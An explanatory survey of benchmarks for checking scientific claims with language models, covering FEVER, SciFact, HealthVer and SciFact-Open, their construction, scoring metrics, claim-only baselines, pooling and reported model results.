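# Benchmarks for checking scientific claims with language models, and what they test

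## The task: a claim, some evidence and a verdict

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a scientific claim. A computer system receives a claim and some evidence, which may be the abstract of a study, a few sentences from an encyclopedia, a table or a chart. It returns a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. Researchers build such systems, nowadays mostly on large language models, to help reviewers check papers and readers check what they find online. They test the systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of claims and evidence that people have already labelled with the correct verdicts.

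Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, note that recent systems come close to human accuracy on several widely used benchmarks, yet keep failing in practice on claims that take arithmetic or several steps of reasoning. A model might earn a high score by judging scientific claims, or by the much narrower skill of finding the passage most like the claim and comparing the two.

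### One sentence of evidence, three verdicts

HealthVer, a dataset of claims about COVID-19 that Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, drew from web search results, contains a compact example. The evidence is one sentence from a paper's abstract: comparisons of the virus's genome suggest that bats or pangolins might have been its original hosts. The annotators (the people who label the data) set three claims against it:

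- "Coronavirus may have originated in bats or pangolins." Supported.
- "COVID-19 does not have a natural origin." Refuted.
- "The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, China." Not enough information.

The verdict on the Wuhan claim is "not enough information", even though most readers will know the claim is true, because a sentence about genomes contains no information about where the first patients lived. A verdict describes the relation between a text and a claim, which is called entailment. A text entails a statement if a careful reader would conclude the statement from it. The verdict is "supported" if the evidence entails the claim, "refuted" if it entails that the claim is false, and "not enough information" if it does neither.

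So a document can support a false claim or refute a true one, as well as offer no evidence either way. HealthVer also contains the claim that vitamin D lowers your risk of COVID-19, which the annotators marked as supported by one study and refuted by another. This is why Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) chose to label pairs of a claim and an abstract in SciFact, the biomedical benchmark introduced in *Fact or Fiction*. They point out that labelling the claim itself as true or false would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

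In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 claims about molecular interactions for which expert-curated databases record a settled view. When the model was given one expert-chosen abstract per claim, its verdicts matched the settled view 60.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% when it was given five automatically retrieved abstracts instead. The results show that a verdict from one document is a poor substitute for what a field believes. However, 60.3% is not a clean measure of how often one paper settles a question, because some of the shortfall came from the model's tendency to answer "refuted" when it had merely failed to find support.

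### FEVER and the three-step system

Most later datasets are modelled on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which has little to do with science. It contains 185,445 claims about the contents of Wikipedia. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages and asked annotators to turn each sentence into short claims about a single fact. The annotators then altered the claims in six ways, by paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing something in them with a similar thing or a dissimilar one, or making them more general or more specific. Some alterations kept a true claim true, while others produced a counter-claim, which is a false claim made by editing a true one. For example, one counter-claim says that Telemundo is an English-language television network, when it broadcasts in Spanish.

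In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence gave each claim one of the three verdicts and picked out the Wikipedia sentences that justified it. The claims were thus checked against the same text they came from. The guidelines strictly limited the use of outside knowledge. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, so annotators were to answer "not enough information".

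FEVER also fixed the standard design for a system, which has three steps:

1. Retrieve documents. Given the claim about bats and pangolins, the system searches a collection of abstracts for the likeliest few.
2. Select sentences. From those abstracts it picks the ones that bear on the claim, ideally the sentence about genomes.
3. Give a verdict. A model reads the claim next to the selected sentences and chooses among the three answers.

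A rationale is the smallest set of sentences, or table cells, that justifies a verdict. FEVER's main score counts a verdict of supported or refuted as correct only if the system has also found a complete rationale, and SciFact has a similar rule.

Errors accumulate from one step to the next. The system that Thorne and colleagues built used word overlap for the first two steps, giving rare words more weight. The five documents it retrieved contained complete evidence for 55% of the claims that needed any, and the five sentences it then selected from them did so for 44%. The model in the last step gave the right verdict about 81% of the time when it received the correct sentences. The full system gave the right verdict 50.91% of the time, or 31.87% if the evidence also had to be right. The stricter figure slightly understates the system's performance, because in about a fifth of the failures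 that Thorne and colleagues examined by hand, the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed.

These numbers are old, but the design is still in use. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives the last step to small open-source language models. Each model receives the claim and five retrieved sentences, and is told to use nothing else and return one of three verdicts.

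The steps can fail separately, so it matters which ones a benchmark includes. In the given-evidence setting, also called the oracle setting, the model receives the right document and only has to read it. In the open setting, the system must first find the evidence in a collection. Scores from the two settings are not comparable. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran two Llama 3.1 models on four datasets and found that replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' own raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. They repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of political and other claims from the open web. It got 87.3% right with the annotators' evidence and 38.1% with evidence retrieved by word overlap, a difference too large to be a sampling accident even with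 so small a sample.

### Direct evidence matching and four harder demands

Even with the right document, some claims take more work to check than others. Often the task is direct evidence matching, in which one passage states the claim or plainly contradicts it, and comparing the two gives the verdict without further inference. The claim about bats and pangolins is an example, since the evidence nearly paraphrases it. In an extreme case from Rao and Callison-Burch, the document contains a claim about cleaning before a medical examination word for word.

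Other claims can be checked only by *combining passages*. For example, FEVER includes the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires one Wikipedia page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. About 17% of FEVER's claims require combining more than one sentence in this way.

*Calculating* is another difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that puts the boiling point at 212°F. The two temperatures are the same (100 × 9/5 + 32 = 212), but the figure 100 does not appear in the document, and a specialised seven-billion-parameter verification model rejected the claim.

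Scientific text also relies heavily on background knowledge that authors do not spell out. One SciFact claim is that the drug rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies, and the evidence is that feeding it to adult *Drosophila* extends their lives. A reader has to know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly and accept longer life as a sign of slower aging.

The remaining demand, judging whether a study warrants the claim, is the closest to what scientists mean by checking one. In the vitamin D example, the study marked as supporting the claim found that people who were probably short of vitamin D had a predicted infection rate of 21.6%, against 12.2% for people who probably had enough. "Lowers your risk" is a claim about cause, but this finding is an association, and people with low vitamin D may differ from others in many other ways. The study marked as refuting the claim compared 51 countries and found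 no correlation between vitamin D levels and rates of recovery or death, which is hardly evidence about the risk of catching the disease. A strict reviewer could reasonably answer "not enough information" both times. The HealthVer annotators, who spent less than a minute on the average pair, applied a looser standard and labelled which way the evidence points. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tests the stricter judgement with claims that cite a real study and overstate, overgeneralise or misread it.

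### How to read the scores

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the others. If 80 of 100 claims are supported and 20 are refuted, a model that answers "supported" every time without reading anything has an accuracy of 80%.

Two further quantities, computed separately for each verdict, expose it. Precision is the share of the model's "supported" answers that are correct, here 80 of 100, or 0.8. Recall is the share of the truly supported claims that the model labelled as such, here 80 of 80, or 1. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

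$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 1}{0.8 + 1} \approx 0.89$$

For "refuted", recall is 0 of 20 and F1 is 0. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy give rare and common verdicts equal weight. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores, (0.89 + 0) / 2, or about 0.44. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, (1 + 0) / 2, or 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

They are not interchangeable, though. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy (there under the name macro recall) does not depend on how common each verdict is, whereas macro-F1 does. The same do-nothing model on an evenly split test makes the point:

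| Always answering "supported" | 80 supported, 20 refuted | 50 supported, 50 refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Macro-F1 scores of 0.44 on one benchmark and 0.33 on another may therefore differ only because the benchmarks have different mixes of verdicts. The number of possible verdicts also matters, since random guessing among three gives a balanced accuracy of 33%. Different measures can also give very different results for the same system. The strongest system that Usmanova and colleagues ran on AVeriTeC had an accuracy of 71% but a macro-F1 of 0.48, because it did badly on the two rarest of the dataset's four verdicts.

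All these scores take the recorded verdicts as correct, and people do not always agree on them. Annotator agreement is usually given as kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some papers report alpha, which is interpreted the same way. For example, Usmanova and colleagues had two language models independently sort 40 wrong verdicts into model errors, labelling mistakes and debatable cases. The two agreed 72% of the time, but chance would have produced about 38% agreement, so kappa is 0.55. FEVER's annotators reached 0.68 and HealthVer's 0.76. Because both models attributed 38% of the wrong verdicts to mistaken or debatable labels, Usmanova and colleagues advise against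 drawing conclusions from differences of less than about five points.

### The claim-only baseline

A model can also score well without using the evidence. To measure how well, researchers train or prompt a claim-only baseline, a model that is given the claim but no evidence. If verdicts depended entirely on the evidence, this baseline would do no better than guessing. However far it scores above guessing, a full system could do the same without verifying anything.

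Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a model on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%, mainly because of the way annotators had written the false claims. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, and phrases like "yet to" and "failed to" were equally strong signs of a refuted claim. Thorne and colleagues had seen the risk and made their annotation tool highlight the word "not" to discourage lazy negations, but annotators evidently still wrote too many of them.

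Schuster and colleagues then wrote new pairs so that every claim appeared once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it, and its wording gave no clue to the verdict. A leading FEVER system that did read the evidence scored 81.8% on the original supported and refuted claims but 58.7% on the new pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. Much of its apparent skill at verification had come from the phrasing of the claims.

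With today's language models, the claim-only baseline also measures memory, because a model trained on much of the web may have already learned the answer. Researchers call answering without being shown any evidence "closed-book". In the test on AVeriTeC, Claude Opus 4.8 got 81.0% of 63 claims right from the claims alone and 87.3% with the annotators' evidence, a difference of four claims. The baseline can't show whether the model relied on the claims' wording or on memory, but either way the evidence added little. Ai and colleagues dealt with this in three of their five sets of claims by discarding any claim that a language model could answer without looking anything up.

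Another remedy is to keep the claim and edit the evidence. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that does this. Each claim is a real sentence from a paper, presented with the original table or figure and with an altered version that no longer supports it, so a model can't infer the verdict from the claim's wording alone. But the six top-ranked entries used the pairing, typically by giving the two versions opposite verdicts. The best of them judged both versions correctly for 98.1% of claims, compared with 73.8% for the best entry that judged each version separately.

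## SciFact: biomedical claims checked against abstracts

Wadden and colleagues built SciFact in 2020 to apply FEVER's format to research papers. It contains 1,409 claims about biology and medicine and 5,183 abstracts to check them against. Wadden and colleagues wanted claims that scientists had made in their own work, which they found in citations, rather than claims written by annotators editing sentences, as in FEVER.

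### From a citation to a verdict

When one paper cites another, the citing sentence often states what the other paper found. It therefore provides both a claim and a pointer to a document that ought to back it up. The construction had five steps:

1. Wadden and colleagues sampled articles from a hand-picked list of well-regarded journals, from basic science (*Cell*, *Nature*) to clinical medicine (*JAMA*, the *BMJ*). They kept only articles with at least ten citations.
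2. They collected sentences from other papers that cite these articles.
3. Annotators rewrote each citing sentence as up to three short claims, without seeing the abstract of the cited article.
4. An expert in language processing wrote false versions of some of the claims.
5. Annotators who had not written the claim read it next to each cited abstract, chose one of the three verdicts and marked every rationale.

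One of the citing sentences is a call for more research on a signalling pathway in fat tissue, with a mention in passing that IL-6 signalling plays a major role in "atherosclerotic CVD". The annotator dropped the part about future research and spelled out the abbreviation to produce the claim "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

Every claim must be atomic, meaning it states one finding about one aspect of a single thing or process. A sentence saying that virus droplets travel at least six feet and stay in the air for three hours would be split into two claims. Opinions and recommendations do not count as claims.

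The fourth step was necessary because scientists mostly cite papers that support their claims, so citations alone would yield almost no refuted claims. The expert usually reversed the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia." To avoid repeating FEVER's problem, the expert avoided giveaway words and skipped any claim they could negate only by adding a word like "not".

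In the last step, annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts. They gave the rest the verdict "not enough information", though in many of these cases the support is probably in the body of the article, since the citing scientists presumably had something in the cited paper in mind. Wadden and colleagues used only abstracts because they are cheaper to label and because annotators in earlier projects with full papers had agreed poorly. A second person independently labelled 232 claim-abstract pairs. Agreement on the verdict was good, with a kappa of 0.75, and kappa for the choice of rationale sentences was 0.71.

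| Claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 332 | 173 | 304 | 809 |
| Development | 124 | 64 | 112 | 300 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| All | 556 | 337 | 516 | 1,409 |

The collection also contains distractors, which are abstracts of papers that the citing article mentions elsewhere. These tend to cover similar topics, which makes the search harder. Wadden and colleagues decided against searching millions of papers because many would contain evidence that nobody had labelled, and a system would lose points for correctly finding it. SciFact-Open, a later benchmark, addresses that problem with a much larger collection.

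### Do the false claims give themselves away?

To test whether the negations had left clues, Wadden and colleagues trained a model that saw only the claims. It got 44.5% of the verdicts on the development set right, compared with 75.7% for the same model with access to the evidence. Answering "supported" every time would get 41% right. They took this as some reassurance that the wording contains no obvious giveaways.

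In *SCITAB*, which introduced a benchmark of claims about tables, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) reported that 85 of the 100 refuted claims they sampled from SciFact simply negated the original by adding words such as "not". That would be a serious flaw, but it is hard to reconcile with an expert having skipped such claims on purpose.

Their appendix describes the category with 85 claims more mildly, as "Negation (+not) and paraphrasing", and includes in it claims that paraphrase the evidence as well as claims with an added "not". (Of the other 15, six contain a wrong calculation, six a mistake of common sense and three a mistake about specialist knowledge.) The anemia claim would presumably fall in the large category too, although it doesn't contain the word "not". The 85 claims therefore include both simple reversals and rewordings, and it is unclear how many contain a telltale word. Anyone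 could count them, since the training and development claims are public.

I would not read the two findings as contradicting each other in any case, because they concern different shortcuts.

The claim that a high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to anemia reads like any other finding, so a claim-only model cannot tell from the wording that it is false. An abstract reporting that a high count protects against anemia clearly contradicts it. The claim-only result of 44.5% is evidence that the wording reveals little about whether a claim is true. The 85 reversals suggest that most refuted claims simply state the opposite of something in the abstract, and direct evidence matching works well for those.

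A later claim-only test was less reassuring. In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022), a model trained only on SciFact's claims scored well above both random guessing and always giving the most common verdict, and the researchers concluded that the claims probably contain clues to the verdict. Part of the difference may come from the metric, macro-F1. Answering "supported" to every development claim gives 41% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.20, which is much easier to beat. The researchers also note that some of the facts may have appeared in the general text their model was first trained on.

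So the wording of the claims probably provides some clues about their labels, but fewer than in FEVER, where a claim-only model reached 61.7%. The comparison makes SciFact look slightly better than it should, because a model has less chance to learn such clues from 809 training claims than from FEVER's hundred thousand or more.

### How far matching goes

Several design choices make SciFact's claims easy to settle from a single passage. The claims are atomic, meaning each has only one part to check, and Wadden and colleagues required that a single source be enough to check it. Most of the citing sentences they used cite just one paper, because in early trials such sentences tended to produce specific claims that were easy to verify. Of the 893 claims with any evidence, 830 have it in only one abstract. Of the 1,645 rationales they counted by length, 1,542 (about 94%) are one sentence long.

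SciFact also contains no claims that one abstract supports and another refutes. The format allows such conflicts, but they are probably absent because each claim is paired with only the few papers that its source cited. Wadden and colleagues did find a conflict when they ran their system on a large collection of coronavirus papers, using 36 claims about COVID-19 written by a medical student. For the claim that the virus cannot thrive in warmer climates, the system returned one abstract in favour and one against.

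In a later experiment, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* ranked the sentences of the right abstract by their similarity to the claim. For 56% of 166 development claims, the most similar sentence was part of a rationale, and for 94% at least one of the top five was. Abstracts are short, so five sentences can be a good part of the text. Similarity narrows the search a lot but often fails to put a rationale sentence first.

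The same study's result for the last step, the verdict, is more telling. The researchers had a small entailment model judge each of the five sentences separately, then combined its judgements, giving more weight to the more similar sentences. This got 74.3% of 448 SciFact claims right. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which read all five sentences together, got between 70% and 78%, so being able to combine sentences brought little or no advantage. The comparison somewhat favours the small model because all 448 claims were either supported or refuted. Its scoring rule rarely produces "not enough information", whereas the language models lost points by giving that answer.

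Skill at comparing texts also transfers from outside science. In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, a model trained only on FEVER's Wikipedia claims reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 on SciFact when given the abstracts, compared with 0.78 for the same model trained on SciFact. The FEVER model needed an adjustment to reach 0.68, because it answered "not enough information" far too often and scored only 0.21 without it.

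Another version was trained on claims written by a program, which made false claims by replacing a term with a related one from a medical vocabulary. This version scored 0.71, even though human judges found that only 15 of 100 such swaps definitely contradicted the original claim. The model had presumably learned something close to "answer refuted if an important term differs", which was enough for about nine tenths of the score.

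### When one sentence is not enough to match

Even a short rationale can require some reasoning. Wadden and colleagues examined test claims for which their system had found the right abstract but still failed. They identified five abilities that it lacked: scientific background knowledge, telling increases from decreases, interpreting numbers, reasoning about cause and effect, and coreference (working out what a phrase refers to). Because the list comes from one system's failures, it shows that SciFact contains claims that require these abilities, but not how common they are.

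One of the examples is about cause and effect. The claim is that major vault protein (MVP) makes tumours less aggressive. According to the abstract, knocking out MVP leads to a build-up of a small RNA molecule and inhibits tumour progression. Both texts link MVP with less tumour growth, so simple matching would wrongly count the abstract as support. But tumours progressed less without MVP, which means that the protein promotes them, so the verdict is "refuted".

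Another claim is that bariatric (weight-loss) surgery improves the resolution of diabetes. The evidence sentence reports strong associations between the two, with a hazard ratio of 9.29 and a 95% confidence interval from 6.84 to 12.62. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The event here is the disappearance of diabetes, so 9.29 strongly favors surgery. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The verdict is "supported". Because "strong associations" with "resolution" sounds positive, a model that ignored the numbers might well give the same answer and would get the same credit.

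Coreference is common. One claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infant development, and its rationale is a sentence reporting that children in the intervention group developed at least as well as the control group. The sentence doesn't identify the intervention. In *MultiVerS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) examined 128 test cases and found that in 46 (36%), the marked sentences justified the verdict only in the context of the whole abstract. The reading is therefore less simple than the 94% figure for one-sentence rationales suggests.

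The researchers also tested systems on these 46 cases. A system that read the whole abstract gave the right verdict on 61% of them. When the researchers gave it only the sentences it had selected, the share fell to 13%, because it mostly answered that there was not enough evidence, which was reasonable given those sentences. But a system trained only on selected sentences also got 61% right. It had evidently learned to give a verdict whether or not the sentences justified one, and SciFact's scoring rewarded this.

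### How SciFact counts

SciFact's main scores are F1 scores over abstracts. Suppose that two abstracts in the collection support a claim. A system returns three abstracts. It correctly marks one of the two as supporting the claim, wrongly marks the other as refuting it, and adds an irrelevant third. One of its three answers is right, so precision is 1/3. It has labelled one of the two evidence abstracts correctly, so recall is 1/2:

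$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}} = 0.4$$

This is the label-only score. For the stricter label-plus-rationale score, the system must also name up to three sentences from each abstract, and they must include a complete rationale. If the sentences it names from the one correct abstract miss the rationale, its F1 drops from 0.4 to 0. Published scores come from pooling the answers to all the claims before computing precision and recall, then multiplying the result by 100.

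The sentence-level score is stricter because it penalises every extra sentence the system selects. If an abstract has a single one-sentence rationale and the system selects that sentence and two others, it gets full credit at the abstract level. At the sentence level, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, giving an F1 of 0.5.

A system earns no direct credit under any of these scores for answering "not enough information". Correctly returning nothing for a claim without evidence only keeps its precision from falling. In the given-evidence setting, the system receives only abstracts that contain evidence, so it never has to recognise an irrelevant one, which is a good part of what a careful reader does.

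### The scores from 2020 to 2023

Wadden and colleagues' baseline system, VeriSci, follows FEVER's three steps. It retrieves three abstracts by word overlap and uses a separate language model for each of the other two steps. Its F1 for label and rationale together was 46.5 in the open setting and 72.7 when it was given the evidence abstracts. Scores for the label alone were only slightly higher, at 47.4 and 74.7.

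Replacing parts of VeriSci's output with the correct answers showed where its errors came from. At the sentence level, the system scored 39.5 in the open setting, 63.2 when given the correct sentences, and 79.9 when also given the correct abstracts. Errors in finding abstracts, selecting sentences and reaching a verdict therefore each lowered the score by about 20 points, and only the last of these steps involves judging the claim.

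MultiVerS, published in 2021, reads the claim and the whole abstract together and predicts the verdict and the rationale sentences at once. Before training it on SciFact, Wadden and colleagues trained it on FEVER and on two large sets of biomedical papers with automatically assigned labels. Many of these labels come from treating a paper's title as a claim that its abstract supports. This earlier training raised the model's score by about nine points. MultiVerS also uses a much better search method than VeriSci, with a neural network that re-ranks the abstracts found by word overlap.

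In *BEVERS*, DeHaven and Scott (2023) instead kept the old three-step design and word-overlap search, and tuned each part carefully. Their label-only score was the highest of any system at the time.

| System | Open, label-only | Open, sentence-level | Evidence given, label-only | Evidence given, sentence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSci (2020) | 47.4 | 39.5 | 74.7 | 60.6 |
| MultiVerS (2021) | 72.5 | 67.2 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
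| BEVERS (2023) | 73.2 | 58.1 | – | – |
| Second human annotator | – | – | 89.1 | 67.4 |

From VeriSci to MultiVerS, the label-only score rose by 25 points in the open setting but by only 6 when the evidence was provided. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from finding the right abstracts rather than from interpreting them better.

BEVERS leads MultiVerS by 0.7 points at the abstract level, which is too little to be meaningful on a test of 300 claims. Wadden and colleagues estimated that chance in the choice of claims alone gives VeriSci's open scores a standard deviation of about three points. At the sentence level, BEVERS trails by nine points. DeHaven and Scott attribute this to their simple search method, but their abstract-level score relied on the same search and did not suffer. Their method of selecting sentences seems a more plausible cause.

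The human score in the last row of the table comes from 151 claim-abstract pairs that two people labelled independently. One person's answers were treated as correct, and the other's were scored against them like a system's predictions. MultiVerS scored higher than the second person at selecting evidence sentences but lower at reaching the correct verdict. Wadden and colleagues concluded that telling support from refutation "may be nearly 'solved'" for atomic claims when about a thousand labelled examples are available. That conclusion was somewhat generous in 2021, given the eight-point gap to the human score. Its two conditions are a bigger limitation, because few claims outside a benchmark are atomic or come with a thousand labelled examples from the same field.

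### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Results for newer language models are harder to compare because almost every group has changed the test. One reason is that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), where the dataset originated, keeps the test labels private. Its official repository, *SciFact*, offers downloadable labels only for the training and development claims. Researchers who want to analyse individual answers tend to use those claims, which a language model may have seen in training.

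*SciClaims* (2025) describes a language-model system that was not trained on SciFact. When given the evidence, it scored lower than MultiVerS and a small older model, both trained on SciFact, but the gap was smaller than on FEVER.

The three small models in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* were also given the right abstract, cut down to five sentences. Their overall accuracies were similar, at 70% to 78%, but they differed widely on the 152 refuted claims. Qwen3 8B recognised 80% of these, Llama 3.1 8B 39% and Mistral 7B 27%. Mistral labelled 57 of them "supported", while Qwen3 did so for two. Because two thirds of the 448 claims in this test are supported, a model can miss most of the refuted ones and still score fairly well overall.

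*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 87.3% accuracy for a system that has to find its evidence among 2,064 abstracts. The test merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into "unsupported", so the system never has to distinguish a contradiction from a lack of evidence. The paper calls the dataset SciFact-Open, but it has 809 claims, the same number as SciFact's training set. If the researchers used that training set, answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 59%.

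Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, moved furthest from the original format. Their agent searches the web, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions before it gives a verdict. On the 188 development claims labelled as supported or refuted, it agreed with SciFact's label on 159, or 84.6%. The researchers then had experts examine the 29 disagreements.

In 12 of the 29, the experts found that SciFact's own evidence did not support its label. One of these claims, which SciFact lists as supported, is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reports no convincing link between breast cancer and the gene's common variants, but it also reports that a rare mutation occurred in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of healthy controls. The odds ratio is 2.26, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 5.15, so a substantial increase in risk is quite possible.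 The claim applies the study's negative finding about common variants to the whole gene.

Other disagreements arose because the agent judged whether a claim is still true, not whether the abstract supports it. SciFact labels as supported the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the abstract does say so. The agent rejected the claim because later studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. SciFact's label is right about the abstract, but a system with access to the whole web will naturally consider later evidence too.

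For the 17 disagreements that were not plain labelling errors, the experts compared SciFact's reasons with the agent's without knowing which was which. They sided with SciFact in six cases and with the agent in four, and could not decide in seven. Huang and colleagues applied the agent's success rate of four in ten to all 17 and estimated its accuracy at 94.7%. Counting only the 16 cases in which the experts overruled the label gives 93%. Both figures probably overstate the agent's accuracy, because nobody checked the 159 claims on which it agreed with SciFact. If a label was wrong and the agent made the same mistake, its answer still counted as correct.

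## SciFact-Open and later tests in which the evidence must be found

Someone checking a scientific claim in practice has to search millions of papers, while SciFact offers about 5,000 abstracts. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SCIFACT-OPEN*, came closer to this by testing 279 of SciFact's claims against 500,000 abstracts. They sampled most of these abstracts at random from about 6.5 million papers in biology and medicine. Unlike SciFact's abstracts, the sample was not limited to well-regarded journals, so it includes weak studies as well as strong ones.

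SciFact-Open uses SciFact's open setting on a much larger scale, so it tests retrieval and verdicts together. Systems don't have to provide rationales, which are expensive to label.

### Labelling by pooling

The 279 claims and 500,000 abstracts form almost 140 million pairs, far too many to read, so Wadden and colleagues borrowed pooling, a method from research on search engines. Several existing systems search the collection, people label only the pairs those systems are most confident about, and every other pair counts as "not enough information".

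In an invented example, two systems search for evidence about two claims. Each system scores claim-abstract pairs by how likely the abstract is to contain evidence about the claim, and annotators read the three highest-scoring pairs from each system.

| Pair | System A | System B | In the pool? | Contains evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, abstract P | 0.97 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Claim 1, abstract Q | 0.95 | 0.70 | Yes | No |
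| Claim 2, abstract R | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Claim 1, abstract S | 0.60 | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| Claim 2, abstract T | 0.30 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |

System A contributes P, Q and R, and system B contributes P, T and Q. Because the lists overlap, the annotators read four abstracts instead of six, and they find evidence in three. Abstract S also contains evidence, but the annotators don't read it because neither system ranked it high enough.

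This lowers the scores of later systems. Suppose a new system returns P, R and S with the right verdicts and misses only T. Its F1 should be 0.86, but the benchmark counts S as a mistake and gives the system 0.67.

For SciFact-Open, Wadden and colleagues pooled the 250 claim-abstract pairs with the highest confidence scores from each of four systems. After they removed duplicates, 732 pairs remained, and annotators with biology degrees found evidence in 251 of them. Together with the 209 pairs already known from SciFact, this gave 460 pairs with evidence.

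To estimate how many pairs the pool missed, they counted how many of those 209 known pairs it would have caught by itself, which was 171, or 82%. If the pool did equally well on the new abstracts, it missed about 55 pairs there (251 / 0.82 ≈ 306). The true number is probably higher, because the systems agreed much less on the new abstracts than on the old ones, and low agreement usually means there are more pairs left to find.

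SciFact-Open also rescored each system as if that system had not contributed to the pool. ParagraphJoint's F1 fell from 50.3 to 42.3, so a new system that scores 42 is about as good as ParagraphJoint, even though its score is eight points lower.

### Where the points went

All five systems that Wadden and colleagues tested scored at least 15 points lower in label-only F1 on SciFact-Open than on SciFact. The second column of the table gives the number of irrelevant abstracts per relevant abstract in each system's training data.

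| System | Irrelevant abstracts | SciFact F1 | SciFact-Open precision | SciFact-Open recall | SciFact-Open F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 68.2 | 25.0 | 67.2 | 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 10 | 69.1 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 50.3 |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 40.7 | 52.4 |
| MultiVerS, variant | 10 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| ARSJoint | 12 | 71.2 | 46.1 | 37.6 | 41.4 |

VerT5erini was trained without irrelevant abstracts, and three quarters of the evidence it reported was wrong. MultiVerS was trained with the most irrelevant abstracts and was more selective. Its answers were usually right, but it found only 41% of the evidence. The two systems' scores had differed by only four points on SciFact.

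The systems' most common errors were accepting abstracts that had no evidence about the claim and missing abstracts that did. They did not often confuse support with refutation. Search was a smaller source of error, since the 50 abstracts per claim that every system received from the same search engine included about 95% of the recorded evidence. That figure overstates how well the search worked, because evidence the search engine missed could not enter the pool.

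So the systems were still fairly good at comparing a claim with a relevant text, the skill that SciFact mainly rewards. They were much worse at identifying the relevant texts among hundreds of thousands of others on similar topics. Part of the drop is also an artefact of pooling, especially for ARSJoint, which appeared too late to contribute to the pool.

### Special cases and conflicting studies

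The larger collection also contained kinds of evidence that are rare or absent in SciFact. Annotators checked 206 pairs of claims and abstracts, and in 91 of them (44%) the subject of the abstract did not exactly match that of the claim. Most often, the abstract covered only a special case. For example, one claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, and the abstract reports that women with gynaecological cancer live longer if teaching centres treat them. Other abstracts were more general than the claim or covered a related topic, such as a different imaging technique.

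Wadden and colleagues kept FEVER's rules for such cases:

- An abstract that supports a special case supports the claim.
- An abstract that refutes a special case is not enough information.
- An abstract that supports something more general than the claim is not enough information.
- An abstract that refutes something more general refutes the claim.

These rules make sense if a claim means "this is true in at least some cases". Most people would read the sentence about teaching hospitals as a general rule, which changes all four answers. Better survival in one group of cancers would not be enough to establish the rule, and a clear failure in one group would count against it. A system can therefore get a perfect score on SciFact-Open with a verdict that a careful reviewer would reject.

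Conflicting evidence, which SciFact lacks, is also common. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 have evidence both for and against them. Many of these conflicts come from the same mismatch in scope. For example, most of the evidence refutes the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract suggests that it may lower the risk of thyroid cancer. Two studies conflict on the claim that bariatric surgery harms mental health, but both could be right because they measured different things. One found more self-harm and psychiatric treatment after surgery, and the other found fewer depressive symptoms and better self-esteem.

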